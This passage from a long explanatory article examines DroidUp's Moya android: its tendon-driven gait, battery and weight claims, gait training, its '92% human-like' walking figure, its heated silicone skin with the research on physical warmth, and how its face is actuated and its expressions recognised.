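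In an interview with the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost published that September, *Safety and Scenario Adaptation Are Key to Unlocking Humanoid Robot Mass Production* (zhangxinyue, 2025), Li said the team had never aimed for a ranking and only wanted to finish the race without changing the battery. He said that academics, companies and investors had all doubted his lightweight design, and that the race had shown it was feasible. He did not say outright whether Walker 2 had finished on one battery.

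Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that a robot from the phone maker Honor won the same half-marathon in April 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. That is less than a third of the winning time a year earlier. Walker 2's third place is still good evidence that DroidUp can build legs that survive 21 km, but it doesn't show that the company's robots are now among the best walkers.

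### Walker 3 and its six hours

DroidUp showed Walker 3 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to zhangxinyue's article, the robot was 1.7 m tall, weighed 38 kg, ran for six hours on a charge and used 50% less energy, though the article gives no baseline for the last figure. The article attributes the saving to a drive that imitates tendons and to "dynamic coupling", a term it does not explain. The term would fit McGeer's principle of letting the swing of one part of the body carry another, but that connection is a guess.

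The six-hour battery life is easier to check. A 38 kg robot walking at 1 m/s with ASIMO's cost of transport would draw about 1,200 watts, or about 7 kWh over six hours. Lithium-ion batteries store roughly 0.2 kWh per kilogram, so the batteries would weigh about 36 kg, nearly as much as the whole robot. With a person's cost of transport, the robot would draw about 110 watts and need only 3 or 4 kg of batteries. DroidUp has not said whether Walker 3 can walk for the full six hours. If it can, it must be far more efficient than ASIMO was, but if the six hours include long spells of standing at a reception desk, the figure is very weak evidence of how efficiently it walks.

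### What tendons gain and cost

In most humanoids, each joint has a motor inside or right next to it. In a tendon drive, the motor is elsewhere and moves the joint by pulling on a cable or an elastic cord. DroidUp has used tendon drives since Walker 2, and Moya's hip motors and cords work the same way.

The main benefit is a lighter lower leg. A leg has to swing forward and stop at every step, and the effort needed to move each part of it grows with the square of that part's distance from the hip. A one-kilogram motor at the ankle, 80 cm below the hip, resists the swing 64 times as much as the same motor 10 cm below the hip. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used this principle in a running robot modelled on a cheetah. They concentrated 85% of each leg's weight at the hip joint and strengthened the rest with Kevlar strips that acted as tendons, according to MIT News.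 Ranger's ankle motors were also near the hip and pulled on cables.

An elastic tendon can soften the landing and return some of the energy at push-off. Several Chinese universities are working on this. *Multi-terrain adaptive walking control of bipedal robots using passive artificial tendons*, by Mu, Tian and colleagues, combines unpowered tendons with active control. *Enhancing energy efficiency in bipedal locomotion*, by Zhang, Han and colleagues, pairs a springy ankle with control software that takes energy use into account.

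But a cable can only pull, so each joint needs a second cable or a spring to bring it back. Ranger used a spring to lift its foot. Cables also stretch, so the motor's position no longer shows exactly where the joint is. They waste energy by rubbing against their guides, and they need maintenance because they wear and slacken. If a knee cable passes the hip, bending the hip also pulls on the knee, and the software has to compensate. These problems matter more for a robot that is supposed to work in a bank every day than for one that has to finish a single race.

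zhangxinyue's article calls Walker 2 the world's first modular humanoid with a bionic tendon drive. The word "modular" must be doing most of the work there, because tendon drives are an old idea. *QDD-MM* (2026), which presents an open-source artificial muscle for tendon-driven robots, cites a tendon-driven arm from 1991 and Anthrob, a printed robot modelled on human anatomy, from 2013.

### Why is Moya lighter than its own skeleton?

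Walker 3 weighs 38 kg, while Moya weighs 32 kg, or 30 kg according to the June figure. Moya should be the heavier of the two, because it is supposed to be a Walker 3 with a head, padding, heating and silicone skin added.

The reported weights also conflict. Tang Jun said Walker 3 was lighter than Walker 2, but RoboHorizon gives Walker 2's weight as 30 kg, which is 8 kg less than the 38 kg listed for Walker 3. The article that lists Walker 3 at 38 kg also quotes Li as saying that "the DroidUp robot" is 1.7 m tall and weighs around 30 kg. He may have meant Walker 2.

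DroidUp hasn't explained why Moya, at 32 kg, is lighter than the 38 kg Walker 3. Moya is 1.65 m tall, 5 cm shorter than Walker 3, so it can't contain the July 2025 machine unchanged. DroidUp probably built a smaller version and kept the name. Shrinking the whole robot in proportion would only bring its weight down to about 35 kg, before adding the skin, so the company must also have removed something or used lighter parts. RoboHorizon mentions new lightweight lattice "muscle" materials in Walker 3. Alternatively, the 38 kg may include the battery and the 32 kg may not, which would make Moya's low weight much less impressive.

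Li's argument for safety depends on the robot's weight. He told TMTPost that many full-sized humanoids still fall short of safety standards, and that a robot of around 30 kg provides a basic level of safety even in extreme situations. A comparison of fall energy partly supports him. Moya would release about 280 joules if it toppled over from standing, while the 55 kg Tiangong Ultra would release about 530. One such fall happened on 31 January 2026, when Xpeng's IRON fell on its face while standing at a public event in Shenzhen, as TechRadar reported.

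Still, 280 joules is the energy a 10 kg sack gains by falling nearly three metres, and Li's customers include hospitals and care homes, where a robot falling onto a frail person could break bones. How bad the injury is also depends on how hard the robot's surface is, which part hits first and whether the motors cut out in time. Moya's padding should help. Low weight is also a drawback in care work, since a 32 kg robot could hardly steady a 70 kg patient who stumbles. Li's argument works as a comparison between robots, but it doesn't show that Moya is safe around patients, and DroidUp has published no fall or collision tests.

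### How engineers now train a gait

Cornell's engineers planned Ranger's gait by hand and later improved it with a numerical search. Today most humanoid developers let software find the gait by trial and error in a simulator. DroidUp has not described its training method, so the steps below are the usual ones, with examples from other groups.

Developers first need an example for the robot to imitate. They often use camera-tracked recordings of people moving, and adapt the joint angles to the robot's proportions. *X2-N* (2026), about a humanoid that can also roll on wheels, used walking data from AMASS, a large public library of human movement. *A Gait Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Humanoid Robots* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used no human data. (The first author is Bolin Li, not DroidUp's founder.) Its software plans each step by treating the robot as two upside-down pendulums,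 one for forward movement and one for sideways movement. A gait planned this way suits the robot's weight and proportions, while recorded data should produce a more human style, which matters more for an android.

The second step is reinforcement learning. A program called a policy, usually a neural network, uses the robot's sensor readings to control how each joint moves. At first, the simulated robot falls over immediately. The software scores each attempt, adding points for keeping to the requested speed, staying upright and matching the example, and deducting them for jerky movement or wasted energy. It then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and repeats this many millions of times. *A Survey* (2025) traces the method in humanoid robotics back to 1998, when Morimoto and Doya got a simulated robot with two joints to stand up from lying down. By 2019, Xie and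 colleagues had used it to make a real two-legged robot, Cassie, walk robustly.

Much depends on how the developers balance the scores. If they reward stability far more than imitation, the policy may settle on short, flat-footed steps, because these rarely lead to a fall. Too much reward for imitation may produce a robot that copies a graceful stride but falls when it meets a bump. *X2-N*'s developers first trained the robot to step and turn on command on flat ground, and they report that the finished policy kept a human-like style. Energy use also matters, and *ECO* (2026) makes it a constraint in training.

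No simulator matches the real machine exactly, so in the third step developers randomly vary the simulated physics. In one attempt the floor is slippery, in the next the trunk is a kilogram heavier, and in another the motors are weak or respond late. A policy that works under all these conditions is more likely to work on the real robot.

Finally, the developers copy the policy onto the robot, test it and fix what goes wrong. *X2-N*'s policy runs 50 times per second, while a simpler control loop adjusts the motors 1,000 times per second to carry out its commands.

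Moya's design makes this last step harder in two ways. Simulators handle a rigid motor in a joint fairly well, but a cable that stretches and rubs is much harder to model. Moya's skin and padding also add weight and may resist bending at the hips and knees, so a gait that suits the bare skeleton would need more training with the covering on. *The Duke Humanoid* (2024) shows that a modern humanoid can combine learning with passive dynamics, using the natural swing of its legs to save energy. Li's history suggests he would want to do the same, but DroidUp has released nothing that confirms it.

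### The "cerebellar model"

In a company statement in New Atlas, DroidUp attributes Moya's "smooth and elegant" walking and turning to software it calls the Zhuoyide cerebellar motor control model. The cerebellum, whose Chinese name means "little brain", is a part of the brain that coordinates movement and balance. Chinese robotics companies commonly use the word for the software that controls a robot's movement, and call the software that plans and converses the "big brain". AgiBot's senior vice-president, Wang Chuang, credited "cerebellar balance algorithms" for the A2's long walk, according to China Daily. The name therefore describes what DroidUp's software is for, and does not imply that it works like a real cerebellum or differs from what competitors use.

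Li came closest to discussing the training in his TMTPost interview, when he ranked three sources of data for robots. He considers data from highly skilled people, such as artists and doctors, the most valuable. In his view, simulated data, adapted for real machines, is the key to cutting costs, and data from real robots helps with unusual cases. This fits the standard method, but he wasn't talking specifically about walking. DroidUp has not said whether the cerebellar model is a neural network, what movements it learned from or whether it can recover from a push.

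### What "92%" could mean

DroidUp's best-known claim about Moya's gait is that it is 92% human-like, but reports differ on what the figure describes. New Atlas gives it as "92% human-like walking accuracy", eWeek applies it to "walking posture", and Mein-MMO's *Chinese robot generates heat and moves like a human* applies it to the robot's movements in general. DroidUp has not said which of these it measured, or how.

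The choice of method can change the result completely. Take a simplified stride in which a person's knee bends smoothly from straight to 60° and back. Suppose that a robot's knee moves with identical timing but only reaches 45°. At every moment the robot's angle is three quarters of the person's, so the two curves have the same shape and their correlation, a standard measure of whether two things rise and fall together, is perfect. Yet the robot's peak is 25% too low. Other reasonable methods give the same stride quite different scores:

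| Way of scoring the same stride | Score |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the two curves | 100% |
| 100% minus the average error, as a share of the 60° range | 87.5% |
| Share of the stride in which the error is under 10° | 61% |
| Robot's peak bend as a share of the person's | 75% |

Correlation would also miss a permanent crouch, which makes many humanoids look unlike people. If the robot's knees were always 15° more bent than the person's, the score would still be 100%.

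Even with a stated method, the 92% figure would be hard to interpret without a comparison. Healthy people don't all walk identically, so 92% would be very good if two of them typically scored 93% against each other. It would be poor if an old-fashioned robot that walks with bent knees scored 90%.

Reviewers who watched the launch videos were not impressed by the walk. TechRadar's writer saw Moya "gingerly shuffling around" as if after a hard workout, New Atlas's writer compared the gait to her own in heels, and Mein-MMO called the movements "a bit stiff". These impressions come from short clips, but they are consistent with one another and with the stiffness that Tangermann and SlashGear noticed.

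They don't prove that the 92% is false. A score based on joint angles could be high even if the steps are short, the arms hardly swing and each movement stops too abruptly, all of which viewers notice. Speed also affects the comparison. eWeek describes Moya's movements as deliberately slow, and people take shorter steps and bend their knees less when they walk slowly. DroidUp would probably get a higher score by comparing Moya with someone walking at the robot's pace than with someone walking at a normal pace.

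## Moya's warm skin

DroidUp says it keeps Moya's silicone skin, which lies over soft padding, at 32 to 36 °C. Li Qingdu wanted a warm robot because most others "have hard shells and feel cold and mechanical", as Tangermann quotes him in Futurism.

Moya's temperature range is close to that of real skin. *Communication via warm haptic interfaces does not increase social warmth* (Willemse, Heylen and van Erp, 2018) gives 32 to 35 °C as typical for people, so only the top degree of Moya's range is unusual. But human skin temperature varies across the body, and in a cool room a person's fingers can be several degrees colder than their forehead. DroidUp hasn't said whether the range describes differences between parts of Moya's body, the accuracy of the thermostat, or settings that an operator can choose.

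Some research groups use soft layers for sensing as well as feel. Miki, Hasegawa and colleagues put pressure and stretch sensors into layered skin over the joints of a humanoid called Musashi-W (*Design of a Biomimetic Joint-Covering Skin with Tissue-Like Structure to Enhance Proprioception*, 2026). They could estimate a joint's angle from the skin alone, with an average error of about 3°. Similar skin could help Moya's software allow for the stretch in its cords, but DroidUp has not claimed that Moya's skin senses anything.

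### How much heat it takes

Warm skin in a cooler room loses heat all the time, and the heater has to replace it. The loss in watts is roughly

P = h·A·(T_skin − T_air)

where A is the area of skin in square metres and h describes how easily heat passes from the skin to the air. A reasonable value for h in still indoor air is 10 W/m²K. DroidUp has published no heating figures, so the sums below are illustrations and not measurements of Moya.

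If the skin is at 34 °C and the room at 22 °C, an adult-sized body with about 1.6 m² of skin, all of it bare and heated, would lose about 190 W, or 120 W/m². The face and hands cover only about 0.15 m² and would lose about 18 W. Clothes would roughly halve the loss from the parts they cover, to about 60 W/m². The result is plausible for a body of this size, since *Tactile Genesis* (2026), a paper on simulated touch sensors, gives about the same figure for a resting person.

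What this does to battery life depends on how much power the rest of the robot uses. A Walker 3 that walked as efficiently as a person would draw about 110 W and need about 0.66 kWh for its advertised six hours. With the same battery and electric heaters, the running time would be:

| Heated area | Heating power | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 W | 6 hours |
| Face and hands | 18 W | 5 hours 10 minutes |
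| Whole body, unclothed | 190 W | 2 hours 12 minutes |

In a less efficient robot with a bigger battery, heating would matter less because walking would use most of the energy. Heating only the face and hands would be the sensible choice for a robot that wears a suit, as Moya did at its launch. DroidUp could also warm the skin during charging, though that would save only the energy for the initial warm-up.

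### Three ways to heat a robot

DroidUp has not published its method for heating Moya's skin. Stuff describes the temperature as self-regulating, which suggests a thermostat of some kind but doesn't identify the heat source. Obvious candidates are electric heaters, warm liquid and waste heat from the motors.

Electric heaters are the simplest way to warm a robot's skin. A thin film or wire under the skin warms up when current flows through it, and a small sensor nearby measures the temperature. *Toward an Affective Touch Robot* (2020) describes an artificial hand heated this way. Its developers covered the internal bones with aluminium foil to spread the heat, wound resistance wire around them and added a soft coating. They divided the hand into six zones, each with its own wire and sensor. A common type of controller, called PID, set the current according to how far the temperature was from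 its target, how long the error had lasted and how fast it was changing. To keep the surface at about 35 °C, the developers had to set the targets inside the hand at 42 to 49 °C.

The inside has to be hotter than the surface because soft materials insulate. If the skin loses heat at 120 W/m², a heater behind 5 mm of silicone would need to be only about 3 °C hotter than the surface. A heater behind a centimetre of foam would need to be about 30 °C hotter, or 64 °C, which is hot enough to burn someone if the skin tore. So if Moya has electric heaters, they are probably just under the silicone, on top of the padding.

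A heater's control system can also detect touch. *A Soft Robotic Cover with Dual Thermal Display and Sensing Capabilities* (2020) presents a cover whose software estimates how much heat a person's hand adds or removes, so the cover can detect contact without a temperature sensor on its surface.

In a liquid loop, a pump sends warm water through thin tubes under the skin. One heater can supply the whole body, and the controller adjusts the heater and pump using sensors where the water leaves and returns, plus a few in the skin. The warmth would be more even than with wires, and the same loop could carry heat away from hot motors. But each litre of water weighs a kilogram, which is a lot for a 32 kg robot, and a leak near the electronics could cause expensive damage.

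Waste heat is the most appealing option because it needs no extra energy. Nearly all the energy a robot takes from its battery ends up as heat, as in a human body. If 110 W of it spread evenly under 1.6 m² of bare skin, the skin would settle about 7 °C above room temperature, or 29 °C in a 22 °C room. Under clothes it would be warmer. *Tactile Genesis* gives 1,000 to 5,000 W/m² for small actuators under heavy load, many times the heat skin gives off per square metre.

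Moya's motors produce this waste heat at the hips, but people will mostly touch its hands. The supply is also irregular, because a robot standing at a reception desk produces much less heat than one that is walking. The controller would need sensors in both the motors and the skin, a way to move the heat (probably the same liquid loop) and a small electric heater as a backup. Even if DroidUp doesn't use the waste heat, it has to get rid of it, and silicone over padding makes that harder.

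### What a hand feels

Touching a metal railing and a wooden door in the same cold room shows that temperature is only part of what makes something feel cold. The railing feels much colder because metal draws heat out of the hand faster. The property that matters here is thermal effusivity, e, which is the square root of a material's conductivity times its density times its heat capacity. When two thick objects touch, the surface between them almost immediately settles at

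T_contact = (e₁T₁ + e₂T₂) / (e₁ + e₂)

Typical values of e, in W·s½/m²K, are about 1,200 for skin, 540 for silicone and 24,000 for aluminium. For a hand at 33 °C, again as an illustration, the formula gives these contact temperatures:

| Material | Surface at 22 °C | Surface heated to 34 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Silicone | 29.6 °C | 33.3 °C |
| Aluminium | 22.5 °C | 34.0 °C |

Heating therefore raises the contact temperature by more than 11 °C for aluminium but by less than 4 °C for silicone. Much of the improvement Li wants over a cold metal robot comes from the silicone itself. But many humanoids have plastic shells, and plastic has about the same effusivity as silicone, so these robots would feel harder than an unheated Moya but not much colder at first touch.

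The formula describes only the first moments of contact. If the silicone is 3 mm thick, heat from the hand takes up to about a minute to get through it, and then the material underneath starts to affect how warm the skin feels. A handshake ends long before that, but a patient who holds the robot's hand for ten minutes could notice a cold metal finger bone, which would make heating more worthwhile.

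### Do people prefer a warm robot?

The most detailed recent experiment used PARO, a furry robot seal that care homes use to calm older people. In *Design and Integration of Thermal and Vibrotactile Feedback for Lifelike Touch* (2025), Borgstedt, Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrapped a heating pad covered in fake fur around the robot. Twenty junior researchers held it on their laps for five minutes at each of four temperatures, then rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they had been and how much the robot's temperature felt like a real animal's.

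| Temperature | Like a real animal | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| 28 °C, unheated | 2.90 | 4.25 |
| 35–36 °C | 3.90 | 4.30 |
| 38–39 °C | 3.65 | 4.10 |
| 40–43 °C | 2.95 | 3.65 |

The seal felt significantly more real at 35–36 °C than unheated, but no other pair of temperatures differed significantly in realism. Temperature had no significant effect on comfort, although 11 of the 20 participants found the hottest setting excessive. Everyone went through the temperatures in rising order because the pad cooled slowly, so some of them may have tired of the warm seal by the end. The realism result supports DroidUp's choice of temperature range only if greater realism is an advantage. It probably is in a robot pet, but realism may be what puts people off an android.

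Participants also expected the warmth to be spread as in a living body, but the pad concentrated it in one area. That is a problem for the cheap option of heating only Moya's face and hands. Someone who took Moya's warm hand and then touched its cool forearm might find the contrast stranger than a robot that was cool all over.

Two experiments tested robot hands. In the 2012 paper *Can you hold my hand?*, 39 people watched a clip from a horror film while holding a warm robot hand, a cold one or none. The results suggested that warmth and handholding increased feelings of friendship and trust towards the robot. With about 13 people in each group, one or two unusual participants could have changed the results considerably.

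Perpetuini, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Heat Exchange During Tactile Human-Robot Interaction*, asked people to hold both hands of NAO, a small toy-like robot, while it told a story for about 30 seconds. Each person did this with the robot's hands hot, neutral and cold. Cappelletto, Galimberti and colleagues, in *Warming Technotouch up*, report that the 28 participants were all young adults. Participants were less comfortable with the cold hands than with the hot ones (p = 0.013). Cappelletto and Galimberti (2026), in *What Effect Does Your Nonhuman Touch Have on Me?*, write that the robot wore gloves the team had heated or cooled beforehand. They report that hands warmer than the participant's own made people more willing to engage with the robot.

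Comparing hot with cold may exaggerate the benefit of heating, because a precooled glove is unpleasant to hold. The useful comparison for DroidUp is between heated and room-temperature silicone, and the contact calculations suggest that this difference is small.

Other studies give general support for warmth. *HuggieBot*, a thesis on a hugging robot, reports across six user studies that people enjoyed the robot's softness and warmth, and liked being squeezed. In *On the Correlation Between Tactile Stimulation and Pleasantness*, people adjusted an artificial caress until it felt best, and for a smooth stroke they chose 34.5 °C, near the middle of Moya's range. *Warm regards*, a 2024 conference paper, reports positive effects of warm feedback during conversations with a virtual-reality character rather than a robot.

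An artificial hand may not need to be as warm as Moya's to seem human. In *Illusory Sense of Human Touch from a Warm and Soft Artificial Hand* (2015), people judged whether the hand touching their forearm was real or artificial. The warm artificial hand that produced the illusion started at only 28.4 °C. Cappelletto and Galimberti warn that very realistic touch might backfire, and cite research on an "uncanny valley of haptics". Unlike Mori's prosthetic hand, which looked real but felt wrong, Moya's hand might feel right even though the robot's walk and eyes do not.

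### Does physical warmth make people friendlier?

New Atlas called Moya's heating a "clever move" because "many studies" have linked touch, temperature and a feeling of kinship. The best-known is by the psychologists Lawrence Williams and John Bargh, who published two experiments in *Science* in 2008. In the first, 41 people briefly held a cup of hot or iced coffee, then read a description of a stranger. Those who held the hot cup rated the stranger as more generous and caring. In the second, people evaluated a hot or cold therapeutic pack, then chose between a treat for themselves and a gift for a friend. Of those with the cold pack, 75% chose the treat, compared with 46% of those with the hot pack.

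This result has not held up. *Replication of "Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth" by Williams and Bargh* (Lynott, Corker and colleagues, 2014) repeated the second experiment at three sites with 861 people. In the original, the researcher could have given unconscious hints, so this time the researchers did not know which pack each participant had. The table shows how many people chose the treat for themselves.

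| Experiment | People analysed | After cold pack | After hot pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Bargh | 50 | 75% | 46% |
| Kenyon College, US | 294 | 40% | 51% |
| Michigan State University, US | 237 | 52% | 53% |
| University of Manchester, UK | 282 | 61% | 67% |

At all three sites people were, if anything, slightly more selfish after the hot pack. The combined difference fell just short of statistical significance.

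In *No Evidence That Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth*, Chabris and colleagues repeated both experiments outside the laboratory, with 128 and 177 people. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the effects were −0.03 and 0.02, compared with 0.28 and 0.31 in the original experiments.

A more recent attempt at the coffee experiment also failed to find the effect. In *Physical and social warmth*, Koppang, Harem and colleagues (2024) gave 127 students in California and Norway either hot tea or iced water to hold. The temperature of the cup had no overall effect on how warm a stranger seemed, whether or not the students knew the purpose of the experiment. Koppang and colleagues call their result inconclusive because the sample was fairly small, but they conclude that the effect, if it exists, would be hard to use in practice.

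Some evidence points the other way. Koppang and colleagues cite a diary study in which 235 people rated themselves as kinder and more agreeable on days when they felt physically warmer. But a good mood could easily lead people to report both, and the study did not test the effect of touching a warm object.

Willemse and colleagues tested something closer to Moya, a teddy bear with moving arms and a heating pad inside. In their first experiment, 65 people held the bear while it stroked their arm, believing that a stranger was controlling it. Some held a bear at room temperature and others held a heated one, and the researchers told some of those with a heated bear that the warmth was the stranger's body heat. Neither the warmth nor the explanation changed how close people felt to the stranger, how they judged the stranger's personality or how comfortable they were. The researchers found no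 benefit in a second experiment either, in which 62 people received comforting messages from their partners.

These failures do not prove that heating Moya is pointless. Most of them tested whether warmth from an object changes people's feelings about somebody else, whereas DroidUp wants people to feel differently about the warm object itself. The seal and hand experiments test that more directly, and their results somewhat favour DroidUp's idea. But they involved only 20 to 39 people each, and Williams and Bargh's original result came from samples of about the same size. A convincing test would need a few hundred people to hold Moya's hand, with the heating on for half of them.

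Even a positive result would matter only in jobs that involve touch. The technology journalist Kurt Knutsson argued in Financial News that a robot does not need warm skin to give directions. Visitors to a bank or museum have little reason to touch a guide. The case for heating is stronger in a care home, where a resident may want to hold the robot's hand, but a heater fault would also be most dangerous there.

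### Burns, cleaning and wear

A surface at 36 °C will not burn anyone. As a general engineering rule, skin can tolerate contact at up to about 43 °C for hours, but at around 50 °C it can burn within minutes. The parts under a robot's skin may well get that hot. The heating pad inside Willemse and colleagues' teddy bear averaged 50.5 °C, although the warmth that reached people's skin was only 30 to 36 °C.

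Those surfaces stayed safe partly because heat kept escaping. If a resident falls asleep against the robot under a blanket, much less heat escapes, and the surface warms towards the heater's temperature. A controller that only holds the heater at 49 °C would not detect this. The robot would need sensors close to the surface and a cut-out that works even if the software crashes. Residents with nerve damage may not feel a burn developing, and those who cannot move may not be able to pull away. DroidUp has published no safety tests of Moya's heating.

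Hospitals would also have to clean the skin between patients. Silicone generally copes well with water and mild disinfectants, but fluids can collect at seams and around hair, and foam padding soaks them up if the surface tears. Borgstedt and colleagues dealt with this by choosing a heating pad that is machine-washable once its cable is detached. The pad also switches itself off on a timer. The cover of their seal robot comes off in one piece, but a fitted face with motors behind it would be much harder to remove.

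Wear is likely to be the bigger expense. *Tactile Robotics* (2025) notes in its overview of robot skin materials that human skin heals itself. A small nick in silicone tends to grow each time the material stretches. The corners of the mouth, the knuckles and the knees bend most, and repeated bending can break heating wires there. A broken wire would leave a cold patch, and repairing it would probably mean opening the skin. DroidUp has not said how long the skin lasts, what a replacement costs or whether a customer could fit one.

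## Moya's face and eyes

Moya's heated skin has to stretch when the robot smiles. Thu Thao describes Moya smiling, nodding and making eye contact in the South China Morning Post's video, and the Tom's Guide headline mentions a wink. These are all friendly signals, but DroidUp's spokesperson promised a wider range of emotions, "from joy and anger to sorrow and happiness", in a statement that New Atlas translated. The quoted words are probably a stock Chinese phrase for the whole range of feelings, not a list of expressions the company has tested. Reports of the launch do not describe Moya looking angry or sad.

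The wink is the most interesting of these movements to an engineer, because each eyelid needs its own drive and has to close fully under a layer of silicone. *A Face Robot which Imitates Human Musculoskeletal Skin System* (Kaneko, Yoshimura et al., 2026) describes a University of Tokyo face that could neither wink nor blink because its eyelids would not close at all once the skin was on.

### Is 25 a lot?

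The claim that Moya's head has 25 degrees of freedom is weakly supported. Da Costa gives no source for it, and no known DroidUp document confirms it. The same article misstated the price, and its publisher says that AI helps to shape its content. The figure is at least plausible, since *An Android for Emotional Interaction* (Sato, Namba and colleagues, 2022) lists the degrees of freedom of 30 android heads, and only five have more than 25.

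The table compares Moya with some of those heads and with Pengrui, a research robot from *Morphology-Independent Facial Expression Imitation for Human-Face Robots* (2026).

| Head | Degrees of freedom or actuators |
|---|---|
| HRP-4C | 11 |
| Geminoid HI-1 | 13 |
| Repliee Q2 | 16 |
| Moya, according to da Costa | 25 |
| Albert HUBO | 31 |
| Pengrui | 32 |
| Nikola | 35 |

The total number of actuators in a robot's head includes those for the eyes and neck. Nikola, a childlike android head at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, has 29 actuators for the face, three for the eyes and three for the neck. Pengrui has 23 for the face and nine for the rest. If Moya uses six for its eyes and neck, like Nikola, it has 19 left for its face.

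Moya's designers also had less freedom than RIKEN's. Air pressure drives Nikola's face, which makes it quiet and smooth, but the compressor, valves and computer are outside the head, and a walking robot has to carry all of its equipment. Nikola's head alone weighs about 4.6 kg, which would be a seventh of Moya's reported weight. Small electric motors are the obvious alternative, and would fit the clicking that Tangermann heard in the launch footage.

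### Motors under the skin

A robot's face moves when something pulls or pushes on its skin from behind. In Pengrui, motors turn rigid links attached to anchors embedded in the silicone. When an anchor at the corner of the mouth moves up and back, it drags the surrounding skin, and the robot smiles. The skin between anchors only follows them, so the number and position of the anchors limit the expressions a face can make.

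Rigid links give precise control but take up room. Cables are easier to fit into a head but harder to control, according to *Morpheus* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues), which uses rigid parts for the eyes and mouth, where precision matters most. Cables can't push, which is a particular problem for lips. *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses links that both push and pull, with ten degrees of freedom for the lips and jaw. DroidUp uses cords in Moya's limbs but has not described the mechanism in its face.

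Designers usually decide where to place the anchors using the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. FACS divides facial movement into numbered action units, each the visible effect of one or more muscles. A happy face combines unit 6, which raises the cheeks, with unit 12, which pulls the corners of the lips. Surprise combines raised brows, raised upper eyelids and an open mouth.

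Kaneko's team took this approach further by copying human anatomy. They printed 65 flexible muscles, ran a wire through each and pulled the wires by hand to see which of 47 action units they could produce. The face produced 40 without its silicone skin and 30 with it. Some of the losses had causes other than the skin, such as a tongue too short to stick out and tubes that got in the way of the jaw. But the test shows why counting motors, or even working muscles, is a poor way to predict what a visitor will see.

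Silicone also does not wrinkle well. Sato and colleagues left out Nikola's nose wrinkler, chin raiser and lip tightener because the skin prevented them. A certified FACS coder confirmed 17 action units but rated several as weak on the system's five-level scale. The jaw drop reached the highest level, but the lip corner puller, the main movement in a smile, reached only the lowest, "trace".

### How a robot learns its own face

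A robot's skin pulls back against the motor moving it, and it pulls harder the further it stretches. An instruction to raise the lip corner by 5 mm may therefore not raise it by exactly 5 mm, as it would on a computer-animated face. Moving the jaw also changes how the lip corner responds, so a designer who worked out each motor's effect separately would get the combinations wrong.

Engineers therefore measure the finished face. Pengrui's calibration starts from a neutral expression and moves each actuator through its range while a camera records how points on the face shift. Columbia University's engineers put Emo, a head with 26 actuators and silicone skin, in front of a camera and had it make random movements for a few hours (Evarts, 2024, *Robot, can you say ‘Cheese’?*). From the pairs of commands and images, the software learned which commands produce which expression.

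Hu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, applied the idea to speech in January 2026. They recorded 20,000 video frames of random lip movements, along with the motor commands that produced them. To make the robot say a sentence, they use one program to turn the text into audio and another to generate a video of the robot's face saying it. A neural network then reduces each frame to 16 numbers that describe the shape of the mouth. A second network finds motor commands that should produce the same shapes, taking the previous commands into account so that the lips move smoothly.

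The researchers compared the robot's mouth with the generated video for three sentences. Their method's error was between 0.012 and 0.014. The traditional method, which opens the jaw wider as the sound gets louder, had an error between 0.63 and 0.83, worse than picking mouth positions at random. However, the comparison favours the new method because the reference was a generated video rather than a real speaker, and the same kind of network both guided the lips and measured the error. In a survey against two of the simpler methods, the new method received 62.5% of preferences, a clear but much smaller lead.

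Even this robot has trouble with some sounds. Hu and colleagues write that it closes its lips accurately for "b", but Hod Lipson, who runs the laboratory, names "B" and "W" as difficult in Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026). Moya would need to close its lips the same way in Mandarin. Reports of its launch focus on its smile and contain little about how well its lips match its voice, though a mismatch between a lively brow and a badly timed mouth may make an android unsettling.

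DroidUp has not said how it calibrated Moya. Calibration matters more because the design is modular, and a new face with different proportions or thicker skin would respond differently to the same motors. Each face would need its own calibration, and probably another when the silicone ages or a technician replaces it.

### Do people recognise the expressions?

Sato and colleagues tested this with photographs of Nikola showing six basic emotions. Thirty Japanese adults chose one of six labels for each photograph, so guessing would have been right 16.7% of the time. They did better than chance for all six emotions, though the result for anger was only just statistically significant. They recognised happiness 90% of the time, compared with 98.2% for human faces in an earlier study. Disgust, fear and anger were harder to recognise than surprise, sadness and happiness, as they are in human faces.

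So nine in ten viewers can still recognize happiness in a smile that a trained coder rates as a trace. But the viewers chose from six labels, which made the task easy because happiness was the only clearly pleasant option.

In *An android can show the facial expressions of complex emotions*, Diel, Sato and colleagues (2025) showed videos of a harder set of 22 expressions to 120 people in Japan and 120 in Germany, who rated how strongly each one conveyed various emotions. In both countries, the intended emotion scored above the average of the others for 13 expressions, including amusement, boredom and pain. That is a lenient standard, and the intended emotion scored highest in both countries for only three expressions (appalled, sleepy and suspicious).

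The failures matter more for a companion robot. Viewers in both countries failed to recognize shame and embarrassment. Japanese viewers saw suspicion in Nikola's flirtatious face and ranked flirtiness sixteenth. Diel and colleagues suspect the hardware, because the expression needs puckered lips and Nikola can hardly pucker. Puckering is also behind Columbia's trouble with "W". The videos had no sound or social setting, either of which might have helped viewers.

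Speed also changes an expression's meaning. In a third experiment with 30 people, Sato and colleagues played each of Nikola's basic expressions at four speeds, taking from a quarter of a second to two seconds to form. Surprise looked more natural the faster it formed, while sadness looked better slow. This agrees with Mori's 1970 observation about slow smiles. If DroidUp runs all of Moya's expressions as slowly as its other movements, the robot's surprise will probably look wrong.

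Nobody has published a test like these for Moya. One would be cheap, since it needs only short videos and a few dozen volunteers.

### What a microexpression is

In psychology, a microexpression is an involuntary facial expression that typically lasts between 1/25 and 1/2 of a second and supposedly reveals a feeling the person is trying to hide. The idea came from slowed-down films of psychotherapy sessions in the 1960s, and Paul Ekman later made it famous as a way to detect lies.

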